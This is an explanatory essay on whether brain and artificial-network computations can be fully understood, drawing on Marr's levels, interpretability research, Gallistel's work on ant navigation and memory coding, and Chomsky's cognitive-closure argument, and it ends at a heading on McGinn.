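# Are parts of neural computation permanently beyond human understanding? The evidence from brains and artificial networks

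## What it means to understand a neural computation

In neural computation, connected units transform inputs into outputs. The units are nerve cells in an animal and millions of small arithmetic operations in an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition. People can watch either kind of system solve a problem and still be unable to explain how it did so. Scientists may eventually learn to explain it, or parts of neural computation may always be beyond human understanding.

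The psychologist Randy Gallistel has argued that nobody knows how a nervous system carries out even addition. The linguist Noam Chomsky discussed that remark alongside the older idea of cognitive closure, the idea that a mind may be unable to form the concepts it needs to understand some property of the world. Addition is a good test case because everybody agrees on what a correct sum is, so we only have to explain how a system arrives at it.

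Understanding a neural computation is separate from explaining conscious experience. A scientist could learn every step by which a brain adds two quantities and still not know whether adding feels like anything. The question of whether some neural computation is permanently beyond human understanding concerns only the steps.

### Neurons and artificial units

A neuron is a nerve cell. Signals from other cells raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along a fibre to other cells. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another. Some synapses make the receiving cell more likely to fire and others less likely, and their strengths can change as the animal learns. A neuron's spikes look much alike, so neuroscientists often sum up its activity as a firing rate, the number of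 spikes per second. The rate leaves out the exact timing of the spikes, which can also carry information.

A unit in an artificial network is far simpler. It takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result is the unit's activation for a given input, a number that feeds into units further on. The weights correspond roughly to the strengths of synapses, and many researchers compare the activation to a firing rate. A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit with that f has two weights of 1 and a constant of 0, and it receives 3 and 4, its activation is 7. So a single unit can add numbers that reach it as quantities. A network that receives the written symbols "3" and "4" first has to turn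 them into something its units can combine.

A training procedure sets the weights of a large network by starting from random values and repeatedly changing them slightly to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to follow such code in ordinary courses. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them how it distinguishes a cat from a dog.

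Mechanistic interpretability explains an artificial network's behaviour by finding the causal steps inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two things that researchers look for, features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as the presence of the word "blue". Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features in patterns across many units. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable step of a computation. One well-studied circuit in language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text, continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C. In a small model, two parts are enough to do this. The first marks every position with the symbol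 just before it. The second searches for an earlier position marked with the current symbol, B, finds C there, and copies it into the prediction.

### Marr's three levels

Explaining a neural computation takes more than a list of parts and connections. The best-known account of what else is needed comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who moved to MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory in the 1970s to work on vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), Marr distinguished three levels for explaining any device that processes information and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

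The top level, which Marr called computational theory, covers what the device does and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits the rules shoppers expect a bill to follow: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr took these rules to define addition, but other operations also satisfy them, such as adding hours on a clock face, where 9 and 5 make 2. Excluding those operations requires a further rule, such as that each priced item raises the bill. Marr's point still holds, since one can work out what the register ought to compute without opening it.

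The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm. A representation is a scheme for writing down what the device handles. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The choice affects which algorithms are practical, since column addition is easy in the first two and awkward in the third. The algorithm is the procedure the device follows. Most cash registers add the rightmost digits first and carry 1 to the next column when the digits come to more than 9.

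The bottom level is the hardware, such as the toothed wheels in an old cash register or the transistors in a newer one. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register, using different physical parts. The levels constrain each other only loosely, though hardware favours some algorithms. Marr noted that connections in a brain outnumber nerve cells by about ten thousand to one, while a conventional computer has comparable numbers of wires and switching elements, so a brain suits procedures that run many steps in parallel. The last chapter of *Vision* sets a formula beside a piece of retina that Marr believed roughly computes it and a silicon chip made for the same purpose.

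Marr's scheme has never been quite fixed. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) counted four levels, with an extra one for the mechanisms an algorithm is committed to before they are built in hardware. Trained networks fit the scheme awkwardly. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that, without some interpretation of the activations, one can fill in the algorithmic level only trivially, by calling the raw lists of numbers the representation and the whole run of the network the algorithm. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), neural networks also blur the line between algorithm and hardware, so a good explanation of one may have to cross levels. Still, most of the ignorance about both brains and networks lies at the algorithmic level. Scientists often know what a system achieves and a good deal about its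 parts, but not the procedure that connects them.

### Four tests of understanding

Marr's levels describe what a complete explanation contains. Four tests of whether someone has such an explanation recur in the literature on brains and artificial networks.

An explanation should let people predict behaviour they have not yet seen. Barez and colleagues express this as the probability that people correctly predict a network's response to new inputs when they have the explanation, minus the probability when they don't. If the difference is zero, the explanation has not helped people predict what the network will do, however convincing it sounds.

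Understanding a neural computation should also let people predict what happens when someone interferes with the system, because a system can contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to read some fact off a network's activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing the block letters of a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. To find out whether a part matters, researchers have to change it and watch the output. Barez and colleagues give two scores for this. If a network gets 90 per cent of sums right, but only 18 per cent once researchers disable a proposed circuit by overwriting its activations, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. If they disable everything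 except the circuit and the network still gets 72 per cent right, the circuit's sufficiency is 72/90, also 0.8. The two scores can differ. For instance, a circuit can have high sufficiency but low necessity if a second pathway can take over its job.

A stricter standard, which Marr held, is that an explanation should let someone rebuild the function. After physiologists found cells in the visual part of the brain that responded to the sight of a hand, he observed that nobody could learn from the discovery how to program a computer to detect hands. He made the same criticism of his own early theory of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, which he had explained as a memory for learned movements. Even if the theory was right, it didn't help anyone program a mechanical arm. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, mention a version for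 living tissue, in which one understands a brain region when one can describe it accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic part. Copying a network's weights doesn't meet the standard, because it produces a working network without explaining it. For Lillicrap and Kording, real success would be a descriptive language in which programmers could write a strong network for vision or for the board game Go directly, without training.

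Last, a person should be able to follow the explanation, so it has to be short. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short way to judge a position in Go. They hold that, at least so far, meaningful understanding requires compactness. Compactness is not sufficient, because people must also be able to use the short version. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also tie understanding to compression, but they remark that compressing a computer file does not make its contents any clearer.

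Someone can pass the test of new behaviour and still fail the test of intervention. Suppose a clerk has a printed table of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The clerk can predict the cash register's total for any of these pairs, and so passes the first test within the range of the table. Now suppose a mechanic jams the lever that carries from the units to the tens. The clerk fails the second test, because the table doesn't show how the jam will change the totals. Someone who knows the carrying procedure can predict the errors exactly. The register will still give 36 for 21 + 15, but it will give 32 instead of 42 for 27 + 15, and it will lose ten in the same way for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits.

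Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful when it gives the same outputs as the system, and explanatorily faithful when its intermediate steps match the system's. The word "faithful" on its own is best kept for the second, stricter sense. An explanation in terms of carrying is faithful to the register, but the table only matches the register's outputs.

A large trained network produces the opposite mismatch. Someone who has all the weights can use a computer to calculate the network's response to any input and the effect of any change to any unit. In a mechanical sense, this passes the first two tests without error. But the computer does the predicting, and the person using it may have no idea why the network responds as it does. Lillicrap and Kording say they are in this position themselves, because they have a complete description of a network but do not feel that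 they understand how it works.

### Three grades of ignorance

An explanation can fail some of these tests for quite different reasons, and people who discuss the limits of understanding often don't distinguish between them. It helps to separate these reasons into three grades.

A computation is unexplained if nobody currently understands it. This is easy to establish by testing the available explanations and finding that none passes, but that result doesn't show whether people could understand the computation in the future. Barez and colleagues list serious shortcomings of current work on networks, including explanations that cover only some of the pathways behind a behaviour and methods that scale poorly to large models, but they judge these to be open challenges and "not fundamental barriers". This is an expert opinion about the direction of the field and could be wrong, but the shortcomings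 themselves are not evidence against it.

A computation is beyond an unaided mind if it is too large or intricate for one person to follow without notes, tools or collaborators. Much of engineering is like this. No engineer remembers the whole design of an airliner, but a team with drawings and computers can answer detailed questions about any part of it. To put a neural computation in this category, we would want an explanation that passes the tests of prediction, intervention and rebuilding, and each piece of it should be something a person can check. We would also want evidence that nobody can hold all the pieces in mind at once. People would then answer questions about the system badly from memory but well with their aids.

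A computation is permanently unintelligible if no human could understand an accurate explanation of it, even with unlimited time and any aids. Decades of failure to explain a computation cannot establish this, because we would see the same failure if nobody had yet had the right idea. The claim needs positive support, which could be of two kinds.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that it may be impossible to understand a network trained on a complex task, and that researchers might start looking for ways to prove this. A proof that a network has no short description would settle the matter only for those who think understanding requires a compact explanation. For anyone who allows unlimited time and external memory, a long explanation made of graspable pieces would still count, and the proof would show only that the network is beyond an unaided mind. Lillicrap and Kording also raise the possibility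 that humans could never understand such a network but some superhuman intelligence could. In that case the obstacle would lie in human minds, and a theorem about the network alone would not reveal it.

The other kind of support would be an alien concept, one that a machine's computation depends on and that humans cannot come to understand. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, all of mechanistic interpretability rests on the assumption that few or no such concepts exist. Their strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people could understand everything important in the behaviour of intelligent machines, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. They present it as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true, and ask others to state it precisely and then prove or refute it.

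Finding an alien concept would take two steps. Researchers would first have to show by intervention that the network relies on the concept, since a network can contain patterns that it doesn't use. Then people would have to try to learn the concept and fail. A single failure might only reflect a poor teacher or an unsuitable pupil. Repeated failure by different people, with different methods and every available aid, would be much stronger evidence, though it would not prove that the concept is impossible to teach.

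## Gallistel's challenge: how does an ant's brain add?

In a 1999 commencement address at the University of Connecticut, Chomsky quoted Gallistel as saying that we do not understand how the nervous system computes, or even how it carries out "the small set of arithmetic and logical operations" on which any computation depends. Chomsky also mentioned a forthcoming paper by Gallistel on how animals learn, and his description fits a chapter Gallistel published in 2000. The quotation seems to predate that chapter, because when Chomsky used it again in *Linguistics and Brain Science* (2000), he gave the source as "Neurons and Memory", Gallistel's contribution to a 1997 book of conversations with neuroscientists.

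The operations Gallistel has in mind are adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing, ordering quantities and testing whether a condition holds. His main example is an ant looking for its nest.

### The ant's run home

The desert ant *Cataglyphis bicolor* forages on hot plains in Tunisia for insects that have died of the heat. Gallistel (2000) describes a typical trip in *The Replacement of General-Purpose Learning Models with Adaptively Specialized Learning Modules*. The ant twists and turns until it finds a carcass, bites off a piece, and runs more or less straight back to its nest, a hole one millimetre across that may be 50 metres away.

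In 1981, Wehner and Srinivasan tested whether these ants, which lay no scent trails, steer home by familiar landmarks. They picked ants up as they turned for home, carried them more than half a kilometre across the desert, and released them on unfamiliar ground marked with a grid to trace their runs. Each ant set off within a degree or two of the compass direction from the capture point to the nest. It ran slightly further than the distance between those two points, stopped abruptly, and began searching for the nest. In an earlier experiment, Wehner and Flatt picked up ants just as they left the nest and put them down nearby. Those ants had no outward journey to draw on, and they wandered in circles and took a long time to get back, if they got back at all.

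So the ant gets its direction and distance from its own outward movements. It is doing path integration, which means keeping a running sum of one's movements so as to know the direction and distance back to the start. Sailors call this dead reckoning. A ship that makes 5 knots on a north-east course for half an hour has moved 2.5 nautical miles north-east, and the navigator adds that displacement to all the earlier ones. In mathematical terms, position is the integral of velocity over time, and the navigator's sum approximates it in steps:

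new position = old position + latest displacement

Suppose an ant walks 10 metres north, 10 metres east and 5 metres south. The table gives its running totals after each leg, with bearings in degrees clockwise from north.

| Leg | Total east | Total north | Distance to nest | Bearing of nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m north | 0 m | 10 m | 10.0 m | 180° |
| 10 m east | 10 m | 10 m | 14.1 m | 225° |
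| 5 m south | 10 m | 5 m | 11.2 m | 243° |

At the end, the nest lies 10 metres west and 5 metres south of the ant. The distance is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2 metres. The angle whose tangent is 10/5 is about 63 degrees, so the nest is 63 degrees west of due south, on a bearing of 180 + 63 = 243 degrees. The ant could not find its way home if it knew only that it had walked 25 metres in all. If someone carries the ant half a kilometre away, its totals stay the same, and it will run about 11.2 metres on a bearing of 243 degrees from wherever it is put down.

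The table describes what the ant works out, which belongs to Marr's top level. It doesn't show that anything in the ant's brain stores an eastward total and a northward total. The ant could instead store a distance and a direction, which would require a different procedure. It would then have to change 14.1 metres at 45 degrees before the last leg to 11.2 metres at 63 degrees afterwards, and it couldn't do that by subtracting 5 from either number. In *What We Have and Haven't Learned*, a column for fellow psychologists, Gallistel leaves open which of these schemes the brain uses, or whether it uses a more exotic one.

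He adds that the store must not leak. A trip can last half an hour, and the result has to be the sum of every small movement. If the store lost 5 per cent of its contents each minute, a stretch walked half an hour earlier would count for only about a fifth of its length (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21), and the ant would head for the wrong place.

### Bees that had seen only the afternoon sun

To add up its movements, an animal needs to know which way it is facing. Ants and bees can tell from the sun, but the sun moves, and its path along the horizon depends on latitude and season, so they have to learn where the sun is at each time of day.

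Gallistel recounts an experiment by Dyer and Dickinson (1994) on how honeybees do this. The experimenters raised bees in an incubator and let them forage only during the last four hours of daylight, when the sun stays roughly in the west and its compass direction changes by less than a fifth of the angle it covers between dawn and dusk. Then, early one heavily overcast morning, they let the bees forage from the same food source and watched them dance.

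A forager bee that returns to the hive dances in a figure of eight and waggles along the middle stretch. The angle of that stretch from the vertical gives the direction of the food relative to the sun. If the food is due south, at 180 degrees, and the sun is due west, at 270 degrees, the angle is 180 − 270 = −90, and the bee waggles 90 degrees to the left of vertical. Anyone who knows where the food is can therefore use the dance to calculate the bee's estimate of where the sun is.

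The bees had never seen the morning sun, but they danced as though it were in the east until about noon, then quickly switched to dancing as though it were in the west. With the food still due south, a sun in the east means waggling 90 degrees to the right of vertical, so they weren't repeating the afternoon's dance. They weren't extending the sun's afternoon motion either, since their estimates would then have shifted steadily through the morning. Gallistel concludes that bees have a built-in template, with the sun somewhere in the east in the morning and somewhere in the west in the afternoon, and that they learn by adjusting it to fit what they see.

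The subtraction above describes the dance correctly, but a bee might produce the right angle without anything in its brain that resembles a numeral. For example, an internal direction signal might turn by the required amount. Gallistel would reply that such a mechanism still has to subtract, and that someone should find out how.

### Why the sum needs a memory

Neurons do something close to addition when incoming signals combine to change a cell's voltage. But those signals arrive at about the same time, whereas the ant has to add the step it is taking now to the total of steps it took minutes ago. Something in its nervous system must therefore store the old total, make it available for adding, and then replace it with the new one. Computers do this with read-write memory, and Gallistel argues that brains must have it too.

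Animals also use stored totals in more than one way. An ant that has found food at a fixed spot soon goes straight back to it from the nest, so it must have kept a copy of the position. Bees appear to combine two stored positions. In *The Coding Question* (2017), Gallistel describes bees that had been feeding at one site and had watched hive-mates signal another by dancing. When the first site ran out of food, some flew directly from it to the second. If the first site is 300 metres north of the hive, and the second is 300 metres north and 100 metres east, the bee has to subtract the first position from the second to find that it should fly 100 metres east. Gallistel challenges anyone who thinks bees do this without arithmetic to explain how.

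The next step in his argument is more controversial. Most neuroscientists believe that lasting memories consist of changes in synaptic strength. Gallistel thinks synaptic strengths are poorly suited to storing numbers, because the receiving cell cannot read them. In the usual models, the cell receives only the product of the strength and the number of arriving spikes. If that product is 28, the strength could be 4 with 7 spikes, or 2 with 14.

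This is a difficulty for a single synapse in a standard model, but it doesn't rule out every kind of synaptic memory. If the brain sent a test signal that always had 7 spikes, a response of 28 would show that the synapse's strength was 4. Gallistel can fairly ask for evidence that brains do anything like this.

Timing is another problem for synaptic accounts of learning. In *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, Gershman (2022) cites experiments in which synapses changed only if the two cells they connect fired within about 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other. Yet a rat that drinks a sweet solution once and falls ill 12 hours later will avoid the taste afterwards. Slower chemical signals could stretch the window to seconds, and researchers have found a chemical trace in the brain that supports this kind of learning over delays of up to three hours. Gershman doubts that such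 traces explain how the animal links its illness to the taste rather than to everything else it encountered in between.

An ant's running total, however, only has to last as long as the trip. A group of neurons that keep one another firing could hold it as a pattern of activity, without any change in synapses. Researchers have since found circuits in flies that do related arithmetic with the activity of connected cells. This kind of storage is better suited to a running total than to the location of a food site, which the ant must remember until its next outing.

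### The infinitude of the possible

Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam King made a broader argument in their book *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009). *Another Impossibility Argument* (2013), a post on a linguistics blog, describes their criticism that neural networks are in effect look-up tables, like the clerk's printed list of sums. A table has to contain every answer in advance, while a compact procedure, such as carrying, can produce answers that nobody has written down. Gallistel and King call the problem this creates for networks "the infinitude of the possible".

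One of their examples is the scrub jay, which hides food in as many as 10,000 places. A jay remembers what it hid, where and when, how quickly the food spoils and whether another bird was watching. No brain could set aside a cell in advance for every combination of these facts. An ant that used one neuron for each 10-centimetre patch of a desert square 100 metres on each side would need a million neurons to record where it is. Two ten-digit binary numbers, one for east and one for north, can also identify any patch, and storing them takes only twenty switches. Gallistel and King estimated that a reasonably good network for dead reckoning would take up all the neurons in an ant's brain.

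The argument is strong against lookup tables, but a network doesn't have to be one. An artificial unit that can add 3 and 4 can add 3.2 and 4.7 just as well, without a stored entry for that pair. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that one can even wire a neural network by hand to do what a computer's processor does. If that is right, the limits that matter are those on what a network can learn or grow into. The blog's author, who admires the book, admitted that he couldn't check its estimates of neuron numbers.

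### The coding question

The more lasting part of Gallistel's challenge is the question of how the brain encodes numbers. If experience leaves a number in the brain, some physical change must stand for that number, and a rule must determine which change stands for which number. In *Here's Why Most Neuroscientists Are Wrong About the Brain* (2015), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, he described a workshop at MIT where about 20 leading neuroscientists had just heard a talk about writing numbers into DNA and saw no difficulty in it. By his account, when he asked them how one could store a number in synapses, several grew angry or tried to change the subject.

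Codes differ greatly in efficiency. A system that writes each number as a row of strokes may need a million marks to record any number up to a million, while a binary system needs only twenty digits. Gallistel compares a firing rate to the row of strokes, since only the number of spikes matters. He thinks neurons more probably use the intervals between spikes, as a telegraph does. In sensory nerves that researchers have measured, each spike carried between three and seven bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), whereas a simple count would carry less than one bit per spike.

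Synapses could in principle store numbers. One group of researchers found at least 26 distinguishable sizes of synapse in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and calculated that each synapse could store log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. Five such synapses could represent 26⁵ values, or nearly 12 million. Gallistel objects that nobody has explained how a cell would read these values.

Gallistel proposes instead that memory lies in molecules inside the cell and should resemble "a gene to which experience can write". DNA already stores information in sequences of four nucleotides, or chemical units, which cells can read. Ten nucleotides have 4¹⁰ possible sequences, slightly more than a million, which is enough to label every patch in that square of desert. Adding a nucleotide to a string uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy supply, while sending one spike in the cortex uses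 about 100 million. Experience is not thought to rewrite a cell's DNA, so Gallistel suggests looking at short strands of RNA, chemical tags attached to DNA, or proteins that flip between two shapes.

These are suggestions about where to search. Even if biologists found such a molecule, they would still have to discover what writes a number into it, what reads the number out, and how the cell adds to that number. Gallistel himself lists as open questions what the basic operations of neural computation are and whether circuits or chemistry carry them out.

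### A single cell that learns an interval

The best evidence for a memory inside the cell comes from animals that learn a time interval. If a puff of air repeatedly hits an animal's eye shortly after a tone, the animal learns to blink just before the puff is due. The blink depends on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum. A Purkinje cell normally fires 80 to 100 times a second and inhibits the cells it connects to. After training, it pauses when the tone sounds, which allows the blink. The timing of the pause therefore reflects the interval the animal has learned.

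On the usual account, the Purkinje cell gets its timing from the network. *Flow of Time*, a review, describes a version in which a tone sets off a changing pattern of activity among a huge number of small neurons called granule cells. Different granule cells are active at different moments, so which ones are active indicates how much time has passed since the tone. The Purkinje cell would only need to change its synapses with the granule cells active at the right time.

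In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014) worked with ferrets whose forebrains they had disconnected. They bypassed the granule cells and electrically stimulated the fibres that run directly to a Purkinje cell. This stimulation replaced the tone and had no changing pattern that could serve as a clock. A fixed time later, they stimulated the fibre that normally signals the puff. After 30 to more than 200 pairings, the Purkinje cell began to pause in response to the first stimulation alone. The pause matched the interval used in training, even when the stimulation went on for longer. It also persisted when drugs blocked nearby inhibitory neurons, which might otherwise have shaped the response.

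If a cell receives an unpatterned input and still responds with the right timing, the timing must come from within the cell. A later review, *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements*, adds that blocking one type of receptor on the cell disrupts the timing, but that the exact mechanism is still unknown. Synapses could still play a role. Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021), in *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, modelled a chemical timer inside the Purkinje cell's individual synapses, where it would be part of both the cell and the connection.

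The experiment only partly addresses the ant's problem. It is good evidence that one cell can store a duration of several hundred milliseconds, but the cell did not add that duration to another, and nobody has read a number from a molecule inside it.

### What synapses contribute

Everyone in this dispute agrees that synapses change when animals learn. *Bridging neurobiological mechanisms and translational applications in cognitive science*, a report on a 2025 meeting, sets out the mainstream view that the engram, the physical trace of a memory, lies in synaptic connections. Researchers can now make synapses between chosen groups of cells glow, which lets them watch the connections among cells that took part in learning. Experiments that alter synapses provide stronger evidence. Gershman cites one in which Nabavi and colleagues (2014) used light to strengthen and weaken synapses in the amygdala,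 a region involved in fear, and created a fear memory, switched it off and brought it back. In another, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) erased the small outgrowths that had formed on neurons during learning, which disrupted the associated memory.

Gershman thinks these results show less than they seem to. An animal may need its synapses to act on a memory stored elsewhere, just as cutting the wire to a loudspeaker stops the music without damaging the recording. He therefore calls the evidence that synapses store information "quite weak", though he accepts that they matter for expressing it. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* cites cases in sea slugs and in the mammalian hippocampus where a long-term memory outlasted the synaptic changes. *A computational framework for epigenetic plasticity in memory* (2025 or later) states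 that no experiment has yet directly proved that synaptic changes from learning stay stable over long periods.

But Gershman thinks synaptic change does store something. It may use about 10 per cent of the cortex's energy, which would be odd if it had no function in memory. He proposes that molecules inside cells store a generative model, which represents how hidden causes produce what the animal senses, for instance that rain makes streets wet. Synapses would store an inference model, a learned shortcut for guessing the cause from what the animal senses, for instance that it has rained when the street is wet. His theory depends on molecules that are as hypothetical as Gallistel's.

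Work from 2025 onwards has not settled the matter. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* describes the synaptic and molecular accounts as incompatible explanations of where the engram is, and holds that each side must account for the other's results. It cites a study by Kukushkin and colleagues of cells that are not neurons and have no synapses. These cells showed a forgetting curve and responded differently to spaced and bunched repetition, both familiar features of memory. That makes memory inside a cell more plausible, but it falls far short of showing that a cell can store a distance that a brain can use in a sum. Some researchers have changed sides, including David Glanzman of UCLA. He used to hold the synaptic view, but his own and others' experiments convinced him that memory resides in the nuclei of neurons, as he explains in *BI 172 David Glanzman*, an episode of the podcast Brain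 Inspired.

### Looking in the wrong place

In the announcement of a 2014 lecture in Harvard's *MBB Distinguished Lectures*, Gallistel complained that accounts of how the brain computes concentrate on the wiring between neurons, and suggested that researchers may have badly underestimated what a single neuron can do. Taking genetics as his model, he hopes in *The Coding Question* that scientists will one day read an animal's past experience from its neurons as readily as geneticists now read DNA.

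He is less sure how long this will take. In his column he wrote that "we do not yet know" how the brain implements the basic operations of arithmetic and logic. He had wanted to learn the physical basis of memory since he was an undergraduate, and he was beginning to think that he would not learn it in his lifetime. But science often moves in sudden spurts, he added, "so I still hope to know it". He would have no reason to hope for that if he thought human minds could never grasp the answer, so on his account the ant's addition is unexplained but not beyond human understanding.

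## The argument that some questions are closed to human minds

Gallistel hopes that scientists will find out how the ant adds. Chomsky, who has quoted Gallistel's remark more than once, thinks people should expect that they will never be able to answer some questions. Chomsky's reasons come from biology and would apply even to questions that nobody has yet tried to answer.

### Problems and mysteries

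In the mid-1970s, Chomsky began to separate problems, which human minds can solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. Chomsky (2014) returned to the distinction in a lecture called "What Can We Understand?", drawing on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce held that people hit on correct theories only because their minds limit them to a narrow range of "admissible hypotheses". Infinitely many explanations fit any set of observations, so a mind without this limit would have nowhere to start. But the limit also excludes other hypotheses, some of which may be true.

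Chomsky (2014) sees the same trade-off in the body. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, a talk at the Vatican, he pointed out that the genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings. An embryo with no such constraints would become a shapeless blob. He expects minds to work the same way, and calls this a truism. Others call it "mysterianism", after the philosopher Owen Flanagan's name for the view that science may never completely explain consciousness.

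Chomsky's favourite example is a rat in a maze. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* discusses one in which the rule is to turn right at every prime number. If the junctions were numbered, the rat would have to turn right at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 and left at the others. It might memorise a short run of turns, but it couldn't work out which way to turn at junctions it had never reached. It has no concept of a prime, and Chomsky thinks no amount of training would give it one. He cites no experiment, though the example is plausible without one.

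A mystery is therefore always a mystery for some species. Chomsky adds that humans cannot match the navigation of ants and bees without instruments, because we lack the capacity for it. This comparison conflates being unable to perform a computation with being unable to understand it, and only the second would make a neural computation permanently unintelligible. Most people couldn't keep a running total of half an hour's twists and turns in their heads, but a navigator with a compass and paper can keep one and explain what it is for. An ant also keeps the total, presumably without knowing that it is adding.

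The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued along similar lines to Chomsky. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, breaks Fodor's version into steps:

1. The human mind has a definite inborn structure.
2. That structure limits the thoughts a human can have.
3. A mind with such limits cannot think some of the truths about the world.

If all three are true, some truths are closed to us. Vlerick accepts the first two but rejects the third, because there is often more than one way to represent the same thing. He imagines one creature that locates a point by two coordinates and another that keeps dividing the area into smaller and smaller frames. On a board of eight squares by eight, the first might say that a counter is 5 squares from the west edge and 3 from the south, counting from zero. The second would say that it is in the south-east quarter, in the north-west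 quarter of that, and in the north-east square of that. Both descriptions give the same location, even if neither creature can think in the other's terms.

So a limit on how we think doesn't automatically limit what we can think about, but it may, because some systems of representation can express less than others. Chomsky's own example is that the whole numbers are infinite but leave out most of the numbers on a ruler. A creature that could count only whole squares could never give the exact position of a counter that straddled two. Whether step 3 is true depends on how powerful human thought is, which the first two steps don't establish.

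### An intelligible world and intelligible theories

Chomsky believes science has already run into a limit of this kind. Galileo and his successors thought of the world as a machine whose parts push and pull each other by direct contact. Galileo considered a theory intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build a device that worked as it described.

Isaac Newton's theory of gravity did not meet that standard. It holds that any two masses attract each other across empty space with a force

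F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so the Earth's pull there is 60², or 3,600, times weaker. The formula gives the right answer, but it includes nothing that could carry the pull across the gap. Newton himself called action at a distance "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it, and he spent the rest of his life looking for a way around it.

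In his history of England, the philosopher David Hume wrote that Newton had shown the imperfections of the mechanical view, and had thereby returned nature's "ultimate secrets" to an obscurity "in which they ever did and ever will remain". Hume also had a separate reason for pessimism, since he doubted that people can be sure of anything beyond how things appear to them.

On Chomsky's reading, scientists then quietly lowered their aims. They gave up on an intelligible world, meaning one whose workings people could picture. They settled for intelligible theories, which people can state and use even when the theories describe something inconceivable. Later generations grew so used to forces that they forgot there had been a difficulty.

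This is a fair account of what Newton and Hume thought, but almost nothing meets the standard it sets. Forces between atoms hold the toothed wheels of a cash register together, and these forces also act across gaps. If that makes gravity unintelligible, the cash register is unintelligible too, and failing the standard would not show that neurons are special. The usual tests of understanding, such as predicting what a system will do when somebody interferes with it, require only an intelligible theory, and Newton's theory passed them easily.

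Hume's "ever will remain" was also a prediction. In 1915, Albert Einstein replaced the pull across empty space, which had troubled Newton, with a theory in which masses bend the space and time around them and the effect spreads no faster than light. Chomsky could answer that bent space is no easier to picture than a pull across a void, but then he would again be asking for a picture rather than a theory.

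### From Gallistel's remark to Hume's secrets

In the 1999 address at UConn, Chomsky began with Gallistel's remark about arithmetic. He then cited another neuroscientist, who called the ability to recognise a continuous vertical line a mystery that neurology has not "yet" solved. Chomsky warned his audience about the word "yet". Scientists may not even know whether they are studying the right mechanisms. He then told the story of Newton and Hume, and closed by advising his listeners to keep Hume's conclusion in mind.

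Gallistel's remark supports the warning about mechanisms. Chomsky compared neuroscience to pre-1930s chemistry. In the late 1920s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell observed that chemical laws could not "at present" be reduced to physical ones. They could never have been reduced to the physics Russell had learned. Physics had to change, through quantum theory, before the chemist Linus Pauling could unite it with chemistry. Brain science may need a similar upheaval before it can explain addition. At the Vatican, Chomsky cited Gallistel and King as critics whose work might guide the rethinking.

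But people did eventually find the explanation in chemistry, and neither that history nor Gallistel's remark suggests that the answer lies beyond human minds. Chomsky's case for Hume's conclusion rests on Newton, so it would be no stronger or weaker if somebody had already worked out how the ant adds.

Chomsky gave other examples of likely mysteries. He said in the address that researchers can study how a cockroach walks or how a person reaches for a cup, but that hardly anyone asks why the animal carries out one plan and not another. In the conversation with Moro, he repeated an image from the MIT scientists Emilio Bizzi and Robert Ajemian, who wrote that we are beginning to understand the puppet and its strings but know nothing about the puppeteer. He also mentioned the creative use of language and the experience of seeing red. Addition belongs with walking and reaching, which he said researchers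 can study.

### McGinn's definition and his argument about consciousness

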